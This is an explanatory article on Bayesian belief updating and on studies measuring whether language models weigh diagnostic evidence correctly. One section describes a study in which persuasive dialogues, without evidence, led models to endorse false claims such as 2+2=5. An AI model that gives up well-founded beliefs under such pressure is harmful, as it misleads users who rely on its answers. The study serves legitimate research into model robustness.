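# Why a language model may read diagnostic evidence and not update

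## Diagnostic evidence, belief and belief change

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use such models to answer questions, trace faults in software and interpret research results, and much of this work involves revising a provisional view as new information comes in. Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Diagnostic evidence should generally make a reader more confident of the hypothesis that made it more probable. But a language model may read a test result that is strong evidence against its explanation of a fault, describe the result correctly, and keep the same explanation with the same confidence.

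Whether a model updates on diagnostic evidence matters in practice when its conclusions inform later decisions. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) point to automated research, where a model's judgement of the evidence can determine which hypothesis to pursue and which experiment to run next.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

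Suppose a website goes down the morning after its engineers installed a software update. The hypothesis is that the update caused the outage, and the rival is that a disk failed. From experience with earlier outages, an engineer gives the update a probability of 0.20 and the disk 0.80. She then removes the update, and the site comes back. If the update was at fault, removing it would bring the site back with probability 0.8. If the disk was at fault, the site could still come back because removing the update also restarts the machine, but the probability is only 0.1.

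Bayes' rule gives the confidence she ought to have afterwards. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Her prior (the probability before the evidence) is 0.20, which makes odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 1 to 4. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1/4 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the update, or a posterior probability of 2/3, about 0.67.

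The psychologist Ward Edwards (1966) derived this form in two lines in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. The ordinary version of the rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis H, given evidence E, as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). When the rule is written for each hypothesis and one is divided by the other, P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, cancels out. The evidence then affects the result only through the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the probability of the site coming back had been 0.08 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other, its return would have been a surprise either way but would still have favoured the update by a factor of 8.

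From here on, diagnosticity means how strongly evidence separates two hypotheses, as measured by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence is irrelevant to choosing between the two hypotheses. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the evidence can change an opinion.

### Weight of evidence and decibans

Multiplying ratios makes long chains of evidence awkward to follow, so it is easier to add their logarithms. The mathematician I. J. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and credited Alan Turing with the idea of borrowing a unit from acoustics. Good called the unit the decibel, but in this setting it is now usually called the deciban. A ratio's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. In the example, the prior odds of 1 to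 4 are about −6 decibans, the weight of evidence is about 9, and the posterior odds are about +3.

Good's example was a hat with ten fair dice and one loaded die that shows a six a third of the time. Someone draws a die, throws it nine times and gets eight sixes. The starting odds of 1 to 10 that the die is loaded are −10 decibans. Each six doubles the odds, which adds about 3 decibans, and the one throw that isn't a six subtracts about 1. The total, which can be worked out in one's head, is 13 decibans, or odds of 20 to 1 that the die is loaded.

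Adding weights in this way is valid only if the items of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis. Edwards gave the example of a murder in which the suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Together, these facts incriminate the suspect more than the sum of their separate weights.

Logarithms of odds also give a fair measure of how far a belief has moved. Evidence worth nine decibans raises a belief from 0.20 to 0.67, a gain of 47 percentage points, but raises a belief of 0.90 to just under 0.99, a gain of less than 9 points. Measured in percentage points, the second change looks like an underreaction, although both are correct responses to the evidence.

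### Responsiveness

Responsiveness is the change in a model's log-odds divided by the change the evidence warrants. Suppose a language model starts at 0.20 in the website case and reads that the site came back. The table gives the responsiveness of five possible answers.

| Probability after the evidence | Change in log-odds (decibans) | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1.5 | −0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
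| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.67 | 9.0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 12.0 | 1.33 |

A value below 1 is underreaction, a value above 1 is overreaction, and a negative value means the belief moved in the wrong direction. A model that answers 0.30 has moved its belief in the right direction, but only about a quarter as far as the evidence warrants.

The figure measures the size of an error but does not identify its source. A model that answers 0.80 may have overrated the evidence, or it may have applied the correct ratio of 8 to the wrong prior, since 8 times odds of 1 to 2 also gives 4 to 1. A model that ignored the prior and started from even odds would answer 0.89, a responsiveness of 1.67, even though it used the correct ratio.

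### Two properties that vary independently

Evidence is diagnostic only relative to a pair of hypotheses. The site's return favours the update over the disk by a factor of 8. A third hypothesis is that the machine had run out of memory, which a restart would cure with probability 0.8. The site's return then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the update and the memory fault, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Good made the same point with his dice. If the die from the hat came up six in all 60 throws, the result would favour the loaded die over a fair one by about 180 decibans. It would also favour the hypothesis that somebody had swapped in a die that always shows six over the loaded die, by 286 decibans. Good thought it natural to consider hypotheses in pairs, but warned that when the odds for one member of a pair are very high, one should remember that there may be other hypotheses.

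Responsiveness to evidence is a property of the reasoner. Two models can read the same sentence about the same website, and one may update its belief by nine decibans while the other does not update at all.

Any combination of the two properties can therefore occur. A model that reads that the site came back has received diagnostic evidence, whether it moves from 0.20 to 0.67 or stays at 0.20. Customer complaints that pages will not load, by contrast, are equally probable whether the update or the disk is to blame, so a model that reads a batch of them is right to stay at 0.20. If it rises to 0.40, it has moved by about 4 decibans on evidence with zero weight. Responsiveness is undefined in this case because it would require dividing by a warranted change of zero, so it is sensible to report the movement itself.

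An unchanged belief therefore does not prove a fault. The evidence may have had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Other good reasons not to update include well-founded distrust of the source.

### Diagnosticity in the world and in the model's judgement

The ratio of 8 in the example depends on how updates, disks and restarts actually behave, which a model can't observe directly and has to estimate. Suppose a model believes that a restart often revives a machine with a bad disk, and puts the probability of recovery under the disk hypothesis at 0.47 instead of 0.1. Its own ratio is then 0.8 / 0.47, about 1.7, and Bayes' rule takes it from 0.20 to 0.30. Its responsiveness is 0.26 measured against the true ratio but 1 measured against its own, because it applied Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken estimate.

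Another model may judge the ratio correctly at 8 and still answer 0.30. It gives the same answer as the first model for a different reason, and better information about disks would help only the first. Researchers therefore use two standards. A coherence test checks whether a model's update follows from its own prior and likelihoods, even if those are inaccurate. A reference posterior is the correct answer, computed from the known process that generated the evidence.

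Outside games of chance, the true likelihood ratio is often a matter of opinion too. In a doctoral dissertation included in Edwards's report, Lawrence Phillips observed that a finding of underreaction is only as valid as the experimenter's model of the likelihoods. When a person or a program appears to underreact to a military signal or a medical symptom, the experimenter may have overestimated how diagnostic it is.

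### What "belief" means, and three ways to read it

Good left degrees of belief undefined, as a primitive notion. Edwards offered a working definition for people, in which your probability for an event is the price you would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if the event happens. That definition does not suit a language model, which has no use for money, and philosophers disagree over whether a model believes anything. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in using a deliberately undemanding sense of the word, in which a belief is a state that carries information, separate from any state that motivates. On the account they adopt, an entity with beliefs should also be sensitive to new information and show some logical consistency, and both are matters of degree. A system that never revised anything would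 therefore have a weaker claim to having beliefs.

Here, a model's belief in a hypothesis is the probability one can read from the model for that hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues use the same definition. They concede that belief ordinarily means more than a single number, but they keep the number because it lets them measure how evidence is weighed.

Testers commonly measure a model's belief in one of three ways, here called readouts. The most direct is to ask the model to write a probability. The second uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The tester asks a yes-or-no question and looks at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the model has written anything. If "yes" has 0.06 and "no" has 0.24, with the remainder on other tokens, the belief is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24), or 0.20. The third is to let the model pick an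 explanation, a bet or a next step, and infer the belief from what it picks.

These readouts can disagree because each depends on its own format as well as on whatever underlies it. A written probability is text, and round numbers are common in what people write. Igoe and colleagues collected over 13,000 stated probabilities from each of several models and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model, whereas a version with a purely numerical output gave a smooth spread. Coarse answers can hide small updates. For example, evidence worth one deciban should raise a belief from 0.20 to 0.24, but a model that usually answers in tenths will write 0.20 both times. Token probabilities are finer-grained, but they measure how likely a word is to come next, which depends on phrasing as well as on the hypothesis. A choice is coarser than either, and will not show an update from 0.20 to 0.30 if the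 model blames the disk both before and after.

A model's choices also depend on more than its beliefs. Igoe and colleagues had models select which biological experiment to look at next. They had trained one model to state well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events it puts at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. When they asked it to choose an experiment, it did no better than models without that training. When they instead calculated the most informative experiment from stated probabilities, the first selection yielded about 2.5 times as much information as that of the best commercial model they had prompted. The calculation also used sample outcomes for each experiment, so this is not a clean comparison of the two ways of selecting. The result still suggests that a model can state good beliefs without acting on them.

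Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that subjects came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. Payment can also affect answers. If the reward is directly proportional to the probability a subject gave to the truth, someone who believes 0.67 earns most, on average, by answering 1. Edwards asked which response most faithfully reflects the internal process when responses that should agree do not, and had no general answer. Any measure of responsiveness is therefore specific to one readout, which has to be the same before and after the evidence.

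### The steps between reading and revising

To get from a line of text to a revised conclusion, a reasoner has to do several things, though not necessarily as separate operations or in words:

1. Notice the evidence: register that the site came back, and that this bears on the cause of the outage.
2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts: how probable the return was if the update was at fault, and how probable if the disk was.
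3. Compare the two predictions, which gives the ratio of 8.
4. Combine the ratio with the prior, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1.
5. Answer or act on the result: write 0.67, or stop ordering a new disk.

A failure at any of these steps can leave the final answer at 0.20. A model that skims past the log entry fails at the first step. Another model may ask only whether the site's return fits the disk hypothesis, and decide that it does because restarts sometimes help. It has then done only half of the second step and has nothing to compare. A model that calls the result strong evidence for the update hypothesis but then repeats its old diagnosis has made the comparison and failed at a later step.

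One step can also distort another. Edwards ran a simulated threat-warning system in which people judged likelihood ratios for incoming reports and a computer combined them. Six of the eleven operators could see the system's current estimate as they worked, and their final log-odds were roughly two-thirds as sensitive as those of the other five. Apparently they adjusted their ratios to produce an overall result they found reasonable, so the combination step influenced the comparison step. The sample was small, however, and one of the six behaved erratically.

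### Edwards on conservatism

Experiments in the 1960s began to study the distinction between the force of evidence and people's response to it, using bags of poker chips. In the version that Phillips ran, the experimenter describes two bags of 100 chips, one mostly red and one mostly blue, and presents a bag that is equally likely to be either. He then shows ten chips, one at a time, as random draws from that bag, returning each chip before the next draw. After every chip, the subject gives odds on which bag it is. Because the contents of both bags are known, the correct odds are beyond dispute. Edwards and his colleagues divided the log of the subject's odds by the log of the correct likelihood ratio and called the result the accuracy ratio, which is the same quantity as responsiveness.

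| Share of the main colour in each bag | Weight of one chip (decibans) | Accuracy ratio, 12 subjects (Phillips and Edwards) | Accuracy ratio, 6 subjects (Phillips's dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.9 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 85% | 7.5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Edwards called the shortfall conservatism. In the larger group, it was greater when each chip was more diagnostic, and subjects overreacted when the bags were least diagnostic. In the smaller group at 70 per cent, five of the six subjects had ratios below 0.9, but the sixth had a ratio of 2.27, which made the average nearly perfect. *Conservatism in human information processing* (1982) gives the rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, which corresponds to a responsiveness between 0.5 and 0.2. The model that answers 0.30 in the website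 case would fall within that range.

Phillips designed his main experiment to distinguish between two explanations. People might misjudge how diagnostic each chip is, or they might judge each chip correctly but combine the judgements badly. His six subjects wrote editorials for a student newspaper, and a computer had counted how often 30 two-letter combinations began or ended words in each man's articles. The subjects first estimated the ratio of these frequencies for each combination, such as how much more often "th" begins a word than ends one. They then saw ten combinations at a time, drawn from either a bag of beginnings or a bag of endings, and gave odds on which bag it was.

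The subjects were far more conservative than with the chips, with accuracy ratios of 0.29 for beginnings and 0.08 for endings. Phillips then applied Bayes' rule to the likelihood ratios each subject had estimated. After he corrected for a general bias towards "beginning", the resulting odds lay between the correct odds and the odds the subjects gave. The conservatism therefore came partly from misjudging likelihoods and partly from combining them incorrectly. The subjects also treated most letter combinations as nearly worthless and watched for "th" and "he", which is closer to failing to notice evidence than to either of those errors.

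Edwards came to regard misaggregation, or faulty combination of the evidence, as probably the major cause. He therefore proposed that people judge the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them. In *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, Wheeler and Edwards tried to distinguish misaggregation from misperception of the data and from response bias, which distorts the answers people give but not their beliefs. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, reviewed later experiments and found overwhelming evidence that people infer too little from new information, even from small samples, and that they also underweight their priors. He still discusses three main theories of why people infer too little, namely mistaken beliefs about what samples look like, a bias towards conservatism as such, and an aversion to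 extreme beliefs. These are similar to the three explanations that Wheeler and Edwards considered.

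## When an unchanged belief is the right response

Phillips's subjects had good reason to update when they saw a poker chip, because neither bag was improbable at the start, the source was trustworthy, the draws were independent and every chip was diagnostic. Outside the laboratory, at least one of these conditions is often missing. The correct response may then be to change a belief only slightly or not at all.

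### Improbable hypotheses

Suppose the engineer with the broken website also considers sabotage, which she expects to be the cause of one outage in a thousand. She finds a login from an unfamiliar address. The probability of such a login is 0.8 if someone sabotaged the site and 0.04 if nobody did, a likelihood ratio of 20. Her odds of sabotage rise from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of only about 0.02.

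Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 outages, 100 would be sabotage, and 80 of those would come with a strange login. About 4,000 of the 99,900 ordinary outages would also come with one, because there are so many of them.

The evidence has raised her log-odds of sabotage by 13 decibans, more than the site's return did for the update hypothesis, but she should still bet on an ordinary fault. Two independent findings of this strength would raise the probability of sabotage to 0.29, and a third would make it more likely than not. A readout that records only her leading explanation would show no change after the first finding or the second.

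### Doubtful sources

Evidence also loses force when the source may be wrong. Suppose the engineer did not see the site come back herself but read about it in a report from an automatic monitor, and there is an even chance that the monitor is broken. A broken monitor reports a recovery with probability 0.45, whatever caused the outage. The probability of the report is then:

- if the update was at fault, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.625
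- if the disk was at fault, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.275

The ratio falls from 8 to about 2.3, so her belief in the update should rise from 0.20 to 0.36 instead of 0.67. A tester who took the report at face value would calculate a responsiveness of 0.39 and call it underreaction.

Noor and Yang (2026) give a general account of this kind of mistrust in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Someone tells an agent that signals come from a process σ. She gives that process a probability of only τ, gives the remaining 1 − τ to some other process ρ, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ. If ρ is uninformative, as the broken monitor is, her posterior never falls outside the range between her prior and the posterior that full trust would give. She therefore looks conservative even though she follows Bayes' rule. Conversely, under a mild condition, an agent in the model who is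 conservative about every process must have an uninformative alternative in mind.

Mistrust weakens evidence more when the evidence is rare, even if the ratio of its probabilities stays the same. With full trust, a recovery with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01 is as strong evidence as one with 0.8 and 0.1. Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity, and prove that dropping it while keeping their other axioms leads to the mixture. For the doubtful monitor, 0.08 and 0.01 become 0.265 and 0.23, a ratio of 1.15. A working monitor would hardly ever send such a report, so it is more likely to come from a broken one. Noor and Yang's own example is a text message in which an acquaintance asks for money, which is so unexpected that it suggests a scam. They note that the prominent models of non-Bayesian updating all keep homogeneity. A tester could therefore tell a mistrustful reader from one that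 is merely slow to update by making the evidence rarer without changing its ratio.

Mistrust could also explain part of what Phillips and Edwards found. A subject who thought each chip had an even chance of being noise would have accuracy ratios of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42 for the 55, 70 and 85 per cent bags. The larger group's measured ratios were fairly close to these for the 70 and 85 per cent bags, at 0.52 and 0.32. But the group overreacted to the 55 per cent bag, which treating chips as noise can't explain.

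### Dependent reports

A second report of the same measurement adds no evidence. Suppose the engineer trusts the monitor, and its alert appears both on her screen and in an automatic email. If she counts this single observation twice, she multiplies her odds by 64 instead of 8 and ends up with a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.67.

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the value of such reports in a simple case in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. A source is right or wrong about a hidden fact and issues three reports, each of which may add its own error. Each report has a 0.65 probability of being correct. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, so it is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the reports always agree. The table shows how many independent reports would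 provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from this source.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | Belief after all three, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Even moderate dependence makes the third report nearly worthless. A reader who barely reacts to it is not being stubborn.

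### Evidence that favours neither side

The customer complaints in the website example had a likelihood ratio of 1. Several findings can also have a combined ratio of 1, even when each is informative by itself. Suppose that after the site's return the engineer runs a disk check, which finds errors that are eight times as probable if the disk is at fault as if it is not. If the two findings are independent, her belief should return to 0.20. Someone who sees only her final answer of 0.20 cannot tell whether she weighed both findings or ignored both.

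### How models count copies and shared sources

Shao and colleagues turned their calculation into a test for language models. Each of the 2,976 cases had two sources with three reports apiece. The prompt gave the prior, the error rates and the source of every report, which is enough to calculate the exact posterior. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 missed that posterior by more than 0.001 in two cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in one. In a separate check, both models updated by exactly the amount a fresh report warranted, and they treated a verbatim copy and a paraphrase alike.

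Two cheaper models did much worse, in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted agreeing reports at every level of dependence. When three agreeing reports were worth exactly one, it gave them the weight of 2.9. GPT-6 Luna repeated the stated prior in 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers. A regression of its answers on the exact weight of evidence gave a slope of 0.28, meaning that it responded to the evidence roughly a quarter as strongly as it should have.

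The comparison is confounded because the testers left reasoning on for the two accurate models and switched it off for the other two. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer. When Shao and colleagues later told it not to, its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998, so part of its skill apparently came from writing out its calculations.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. This is correct when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they have separate errors. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where the reports were fully independent, and their mean squared distance from the correct posterior rose from almost zero to 0.044. Haiku's distance grew by 0.030 in the same cases and shrank by 0.030 where the reports were fully dependent. The instruction can therefore make a model underreact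 when it was already weighing the evidence correctly.

The strong results also depended on the prompt giving full information. When the prompt described dependence only in words and left out the error rates, Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively, down from all 998. Some loss was unavoidable because the prompt no longer contained the numbers needed to calculate that answer.

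Ordinary documents almost never state how their errors are related. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied what happens when a search system passes documents to a model in pieces. They presented four 40-word passages from one document as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order, and compared the probabilities that four small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) gave to two opposing answers. Splitting the document raised the supported answer's share of the probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. Combining passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the supported answer's share by 9 to 32 points.

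These effects are large compared with the effect of the content. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the passages into four records had a greater effect than expanding a single record from one passage to four. The direction stayed the same in a control that equalised prompt length and layout.

Some of this may reflect a sensible guess, since a reader who sees four records and no sign of a common origin could reasonably take them for four sources. But the search software's settings often determine where records begin and end, and the text alone does not always show which passages belong together. Clear labels may help. In Shao and colleagues' test, the prompt named the source of every report, and regrouping the reports under source headings hardly changed the average accuracy of the four commercial models.

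### Recency and stated reliability

To discount a doubtful source, a model must use the information in the prompt about reliability. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* with seven open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model a written summary and a series of 16 risk-score readings, and the model had to predict whether the next reading would be high or low. The summary and the readings pointed to opposite answers, only one of which was right.

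In some prompts, the correct source was the more recent one. In others, there was a sign that the wrong source was unreliable: half of its readings were missing, or a note warned that the observations behind its summary were incomplete or corrupted. Carletti and colleagues found that the models followed recency more consistently than stated reliability. Overlooking the missing readings is partly excusable because the readings roughly follow a straight line, and eight of them can still show where it is heading, but this reason doesn't apply to a summary marked as corrupted.

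The models also had preferences when they had no reason to trust one source over the other. When text and numbers covered the same period and neither carried a warning, a reader with no preference would have been right half the time. But the Qwen3 models favoured numbers, and the Llama and Mistral models leaned more towards text. Nearly all the models did better when the correct source came last in the prompt.

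In another set of prompts, a forecasting tool's prediction contradicted the observations. The prompt explained that the tool had analysed those same observations, so its prediction added no new measurements. The models could still rely on it too much. Deferring to the tool can be reasonable, since a model that reads numbers poorly may do better to trust a tool that reads them well. In this benchmark, however, the tool was always wrong, and the models had no way of knowing that.

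### Findings added to patient records

A medical record can contain findings that should change a judgement and others that should not. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and asked language models for the probability that a patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. Their main model was Qwen3-8B. At 4,545 transitions from one assessment to the next, they held the earlier assessment fixed and added respiratory findings that were worse, better, neutral or redundant.

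| Strength of the added finding | Worsening: change in estimated risk (percentage points) | Improving: change in estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.43 | −11.66 |
| Moderate | +30.86 | −18.72 |
| Strong | +45.21 | −25.55 |

Neutral findings caused no change. Redundant findings moved the estimate by an average of 0.74 points and left it unchanged in 97 per cent of cases. Stated probabilities can hide small changes, but the contrast with the informative findings is clear. Every type of informative finding moved the estimate in the right direction in at least 87 per cent of cases.

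Strong worsening findings moved the estimate much further than matched improving ones. One possible reason is that an estimate of 0.20 can rise by 0.80 but fall by only 0.20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each revision by the largest possible change in that direction. The imbalance then reversed slightly for subtle findings, but a gap of 0.06 remained for moderate findings and 0.16 for strong ones.

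This correction is itself biased. A model that starts at 0.20 and correctly applies a likelihood ratio of 8 moves 58 per cent of the way to 1, but with a ratio of 1/8 it moves 85 per cent of the way to 0. Correct updating from a low estimate therefore looks stronger when the estimate falls than when it rises, and the reverse is true for a high estimate. Among the patients with the lowest earlier estimates, however, Zeng and Zhang measured a gap of 0.32 in favour of worsening findings. If those estimates were below 0.5, the bias would have reduced that gap.

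Bad news may still deserve more weight than good news. Zeng and Zhang matched the findings by strength, but the true likelihood ratios are unknown, and a sharp decline in breathing could be stronger evidence for a ventilator than an equal improvement is against one.

Orderly updating did not make the estimates accurate. On the unaltered records, the model ranked a case that led to ventilation above one that did not only about 54.5 per cent of the time; guessing would achieve 50. Showing the model its own previous estimate increased the error in 46 per cent of cases and reduced it in 30 per cent. It also raised new estimates by an average of 9.5 points, although the current patient data were identical. A model's earlier answer is at best a summary of older data, so it is another form of dependent evidence.

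### Movement without evidence

Testers have known for some time that models may revise beliefs they should keep. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, a dataset in which a further premise sometimes undermines a conclusion the model has already drawn. In an invented example of this kind of inference, a server restarts if an update arrives, and an update has arrived, so one concludes that the server restarted. That conclusion is in doubt if one then learns that the server restarts only if its scheduler is running, but it stands if one learns instead that pressing a button also restarts the server.

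Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, all since replaced by newer ones, and found that they generally struggled to revise their beliefs appropriately. Models that were good at revising when necessary often did worse when no revision was needed. A general readiness to change answers would produce this trade-off, because it raises scores on items that require revision and lowers them on items that don't.

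*AGM-Bench* divides the same problem into separate rules from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory treats beliefs as a set of sentences that a reasoner accepts, and it uses no probabilities.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information |
| Consistency | Do not end up with contradictory beliefs |
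| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new information imply |
| Vacuity | If the new information contradicts nothing, give up nothing |
| Extensionality | Respond in the same way to logically equivalent statements |
| Preservation | Keep beliefs that the new information does not affect |

The benchmark also includes the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which govern repeated revision. Across 2,400 artificial scenarios, seven models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, meaning that they accepted the new information but also changed other beliefs. After several revisions in a row, they kept information that a later statement had retracted and dropped beliefs that nothing had challenged. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than standard chat models but got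 worse faster over a series of revisions.

A high score on Success is not always good, because the postulate requires a reasoner to accept whatever it is told. This rules out two of the good reasons for leaving a belief unchanged, a very low prior and a doubtful source. An engineer who followed the postulate would have to believe there had been sabotage as soon as someone said so. *AGM-Bench* therefore assumes that a model should accept the new information and tests what the model does with it, without testing whether that assumption is right.

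*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports striking cases of models changing their beliefs without evidence. The researchers tried to talk models out of five well-established claims: that 2+2=4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings took place and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Their arguments offered no evidence against any particular claim. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model only repeats its training data and cannot check it, so the model should treat all claims as equally uncertain.

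Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. For each model, they found a line of argument that led it to endorse the false claim or openly suspend judgement on the true one. The earlier models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some of the later ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors. They gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything, or after criticism of how they were arguing.

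A model learns from its training data whether 2+2 is 4 or 5, but pointing this out should not change its belief about the sum. The observation is about equally likely whichever answer is right, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Doubts about the monitor weaken its report, but this argument gives no reason to think that the data are wrong about this sum in particular. If it did justify general doubt about the data, that doubt would also apply to the argument's own premises. Even real counterevidence would have little effect on a belief this secure. If the model started with a probability of 0.999999, evidence that favoured the opposite by a factor of 1,000 would lower it only to about 0.999.

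The dialogues show that these failures occur, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and recorded a failure if it happened in any run. They excluded openly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that a model may have played along without saying so. They also did not test people on the same script.

### Why a test needs both kinds of item

A model that never revised anything would have passed every one of those dialogues. GPT-6 Luna, for example, often repeats the prior, so it would score very well on items whose correct answer is the prior. But a model that yields to any objection would pass a test made up entirely of strong counterevidence. A test therefore needs both diagnostic and non-diagnostic items, matched as closely as possible in length, wording and position.

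The comparison also changes what a score means. Suppose a model moves 6 decibans on evidence worth 9, an apparent responsiveness of 0.67. If it also moves 5 decibans in the same direction on matched items whose evidence is worth nothing, only 1 deciban can be attributed to the evidence.

A test needs more than one type of non-diagnostic item. Qwen3-8B almost completely ignored redundant findings in Zeng and Zhang's patient records, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment its answers shifted by 25 to 26 points when a single document became four records. One study used a stated probability and the other used the probabilities of whole answers, which may explain some of the difference. Evidence of intermediate weight is also useful because it can distinguish errors that all-or-nothing items would confuse. With the doubtful monitor, the correct answer is 0.36, while a model that answers 0.67 has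 ignored the doubt and one that answers 0.20 has ignored the report.

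## Testing updates against the model's own probabilities

The correct answer of 0.36 in the doubtful-monitor case depends on exact figures for how monitors, disks and updates behave. For most real questions nobody has such figures, so a coherence test uses the model's own estimates instead.

### Running a coherence test

In the website case, a tester could ask four questions, each in a fresh conversation:

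1. Describe the outage and ask for the probability that the update caused it. Suppose the model answers 0.20, or −6 decibans.
2. State that the update was at fault, and ask how probable it is that removing it brings the site back. The model answers 0.8.
3. State that the disk was at fault, and ask the same thing. The model answers 0.2.
4. Describe the outage again, add that the site came back, and ask for the probability that the update caused it. The model answers 0.30.

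The second and third answers give a likelihood ratio of 4. The test uses this ratio instead of the true ratio of 8, so the model's log-odds should rise by 6 decibans, bringing its probability to 0.50. They rose by only 2.3 decibans, 39 per cent of the rise implied by the model's own estimates.

The conversations have to be separate because a model that can see its earlier answers may calculate a posterior to match them. Separating them makes the test harder to pass. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that beliefs collected in different conversations often broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Within a single dialogue, stronger models mostly followed these rules.

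Extreme probabilities can make the test too easy to pass. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats psychological experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one experiment, both models gave posteriors close to those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods, as people had done, though the differences were statistically significant. In another, 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 per cent of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence a probability of zero under one hypothesis. The posterior calculated by Bayes' rule is then certainty whatever the prior was, so a model can pass without weighing the evidence against its prior.

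### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran the test on thousands of items and reduced the results to one number per model. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, they calculated:

expected update = log [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

observed update = log [P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E)] − log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across all items, between the model's actual updates and the updates that Bayes' rule implies from its own probabilities. It is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

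GPT-4o wrote the items, which cover ten categories such as novelists. Each category has at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening lines of conversation, which makes 6,460 combinations. Some of the evidence favours one candidate, and some favours several or none. Imran and colleagues calculated all the probabilities from token probabilities. For the prior, they measured the probability a model assigned to "Jane Austen" as the continuation of a sentence about the speaker's favourite author. For the posterior, they measured it again after inserting a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For the likelihood, they named Austen as the favourite and measured the probability of the remark.

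The models came from five families and had been pretrained to predict text, but not trained further to follow instructions. Each row of the table gives a smaller model and then a larger one from the same family. The slope is from a line fitted to observed updates against expected updates, and would be 1 for a perfectly coherent model.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
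|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
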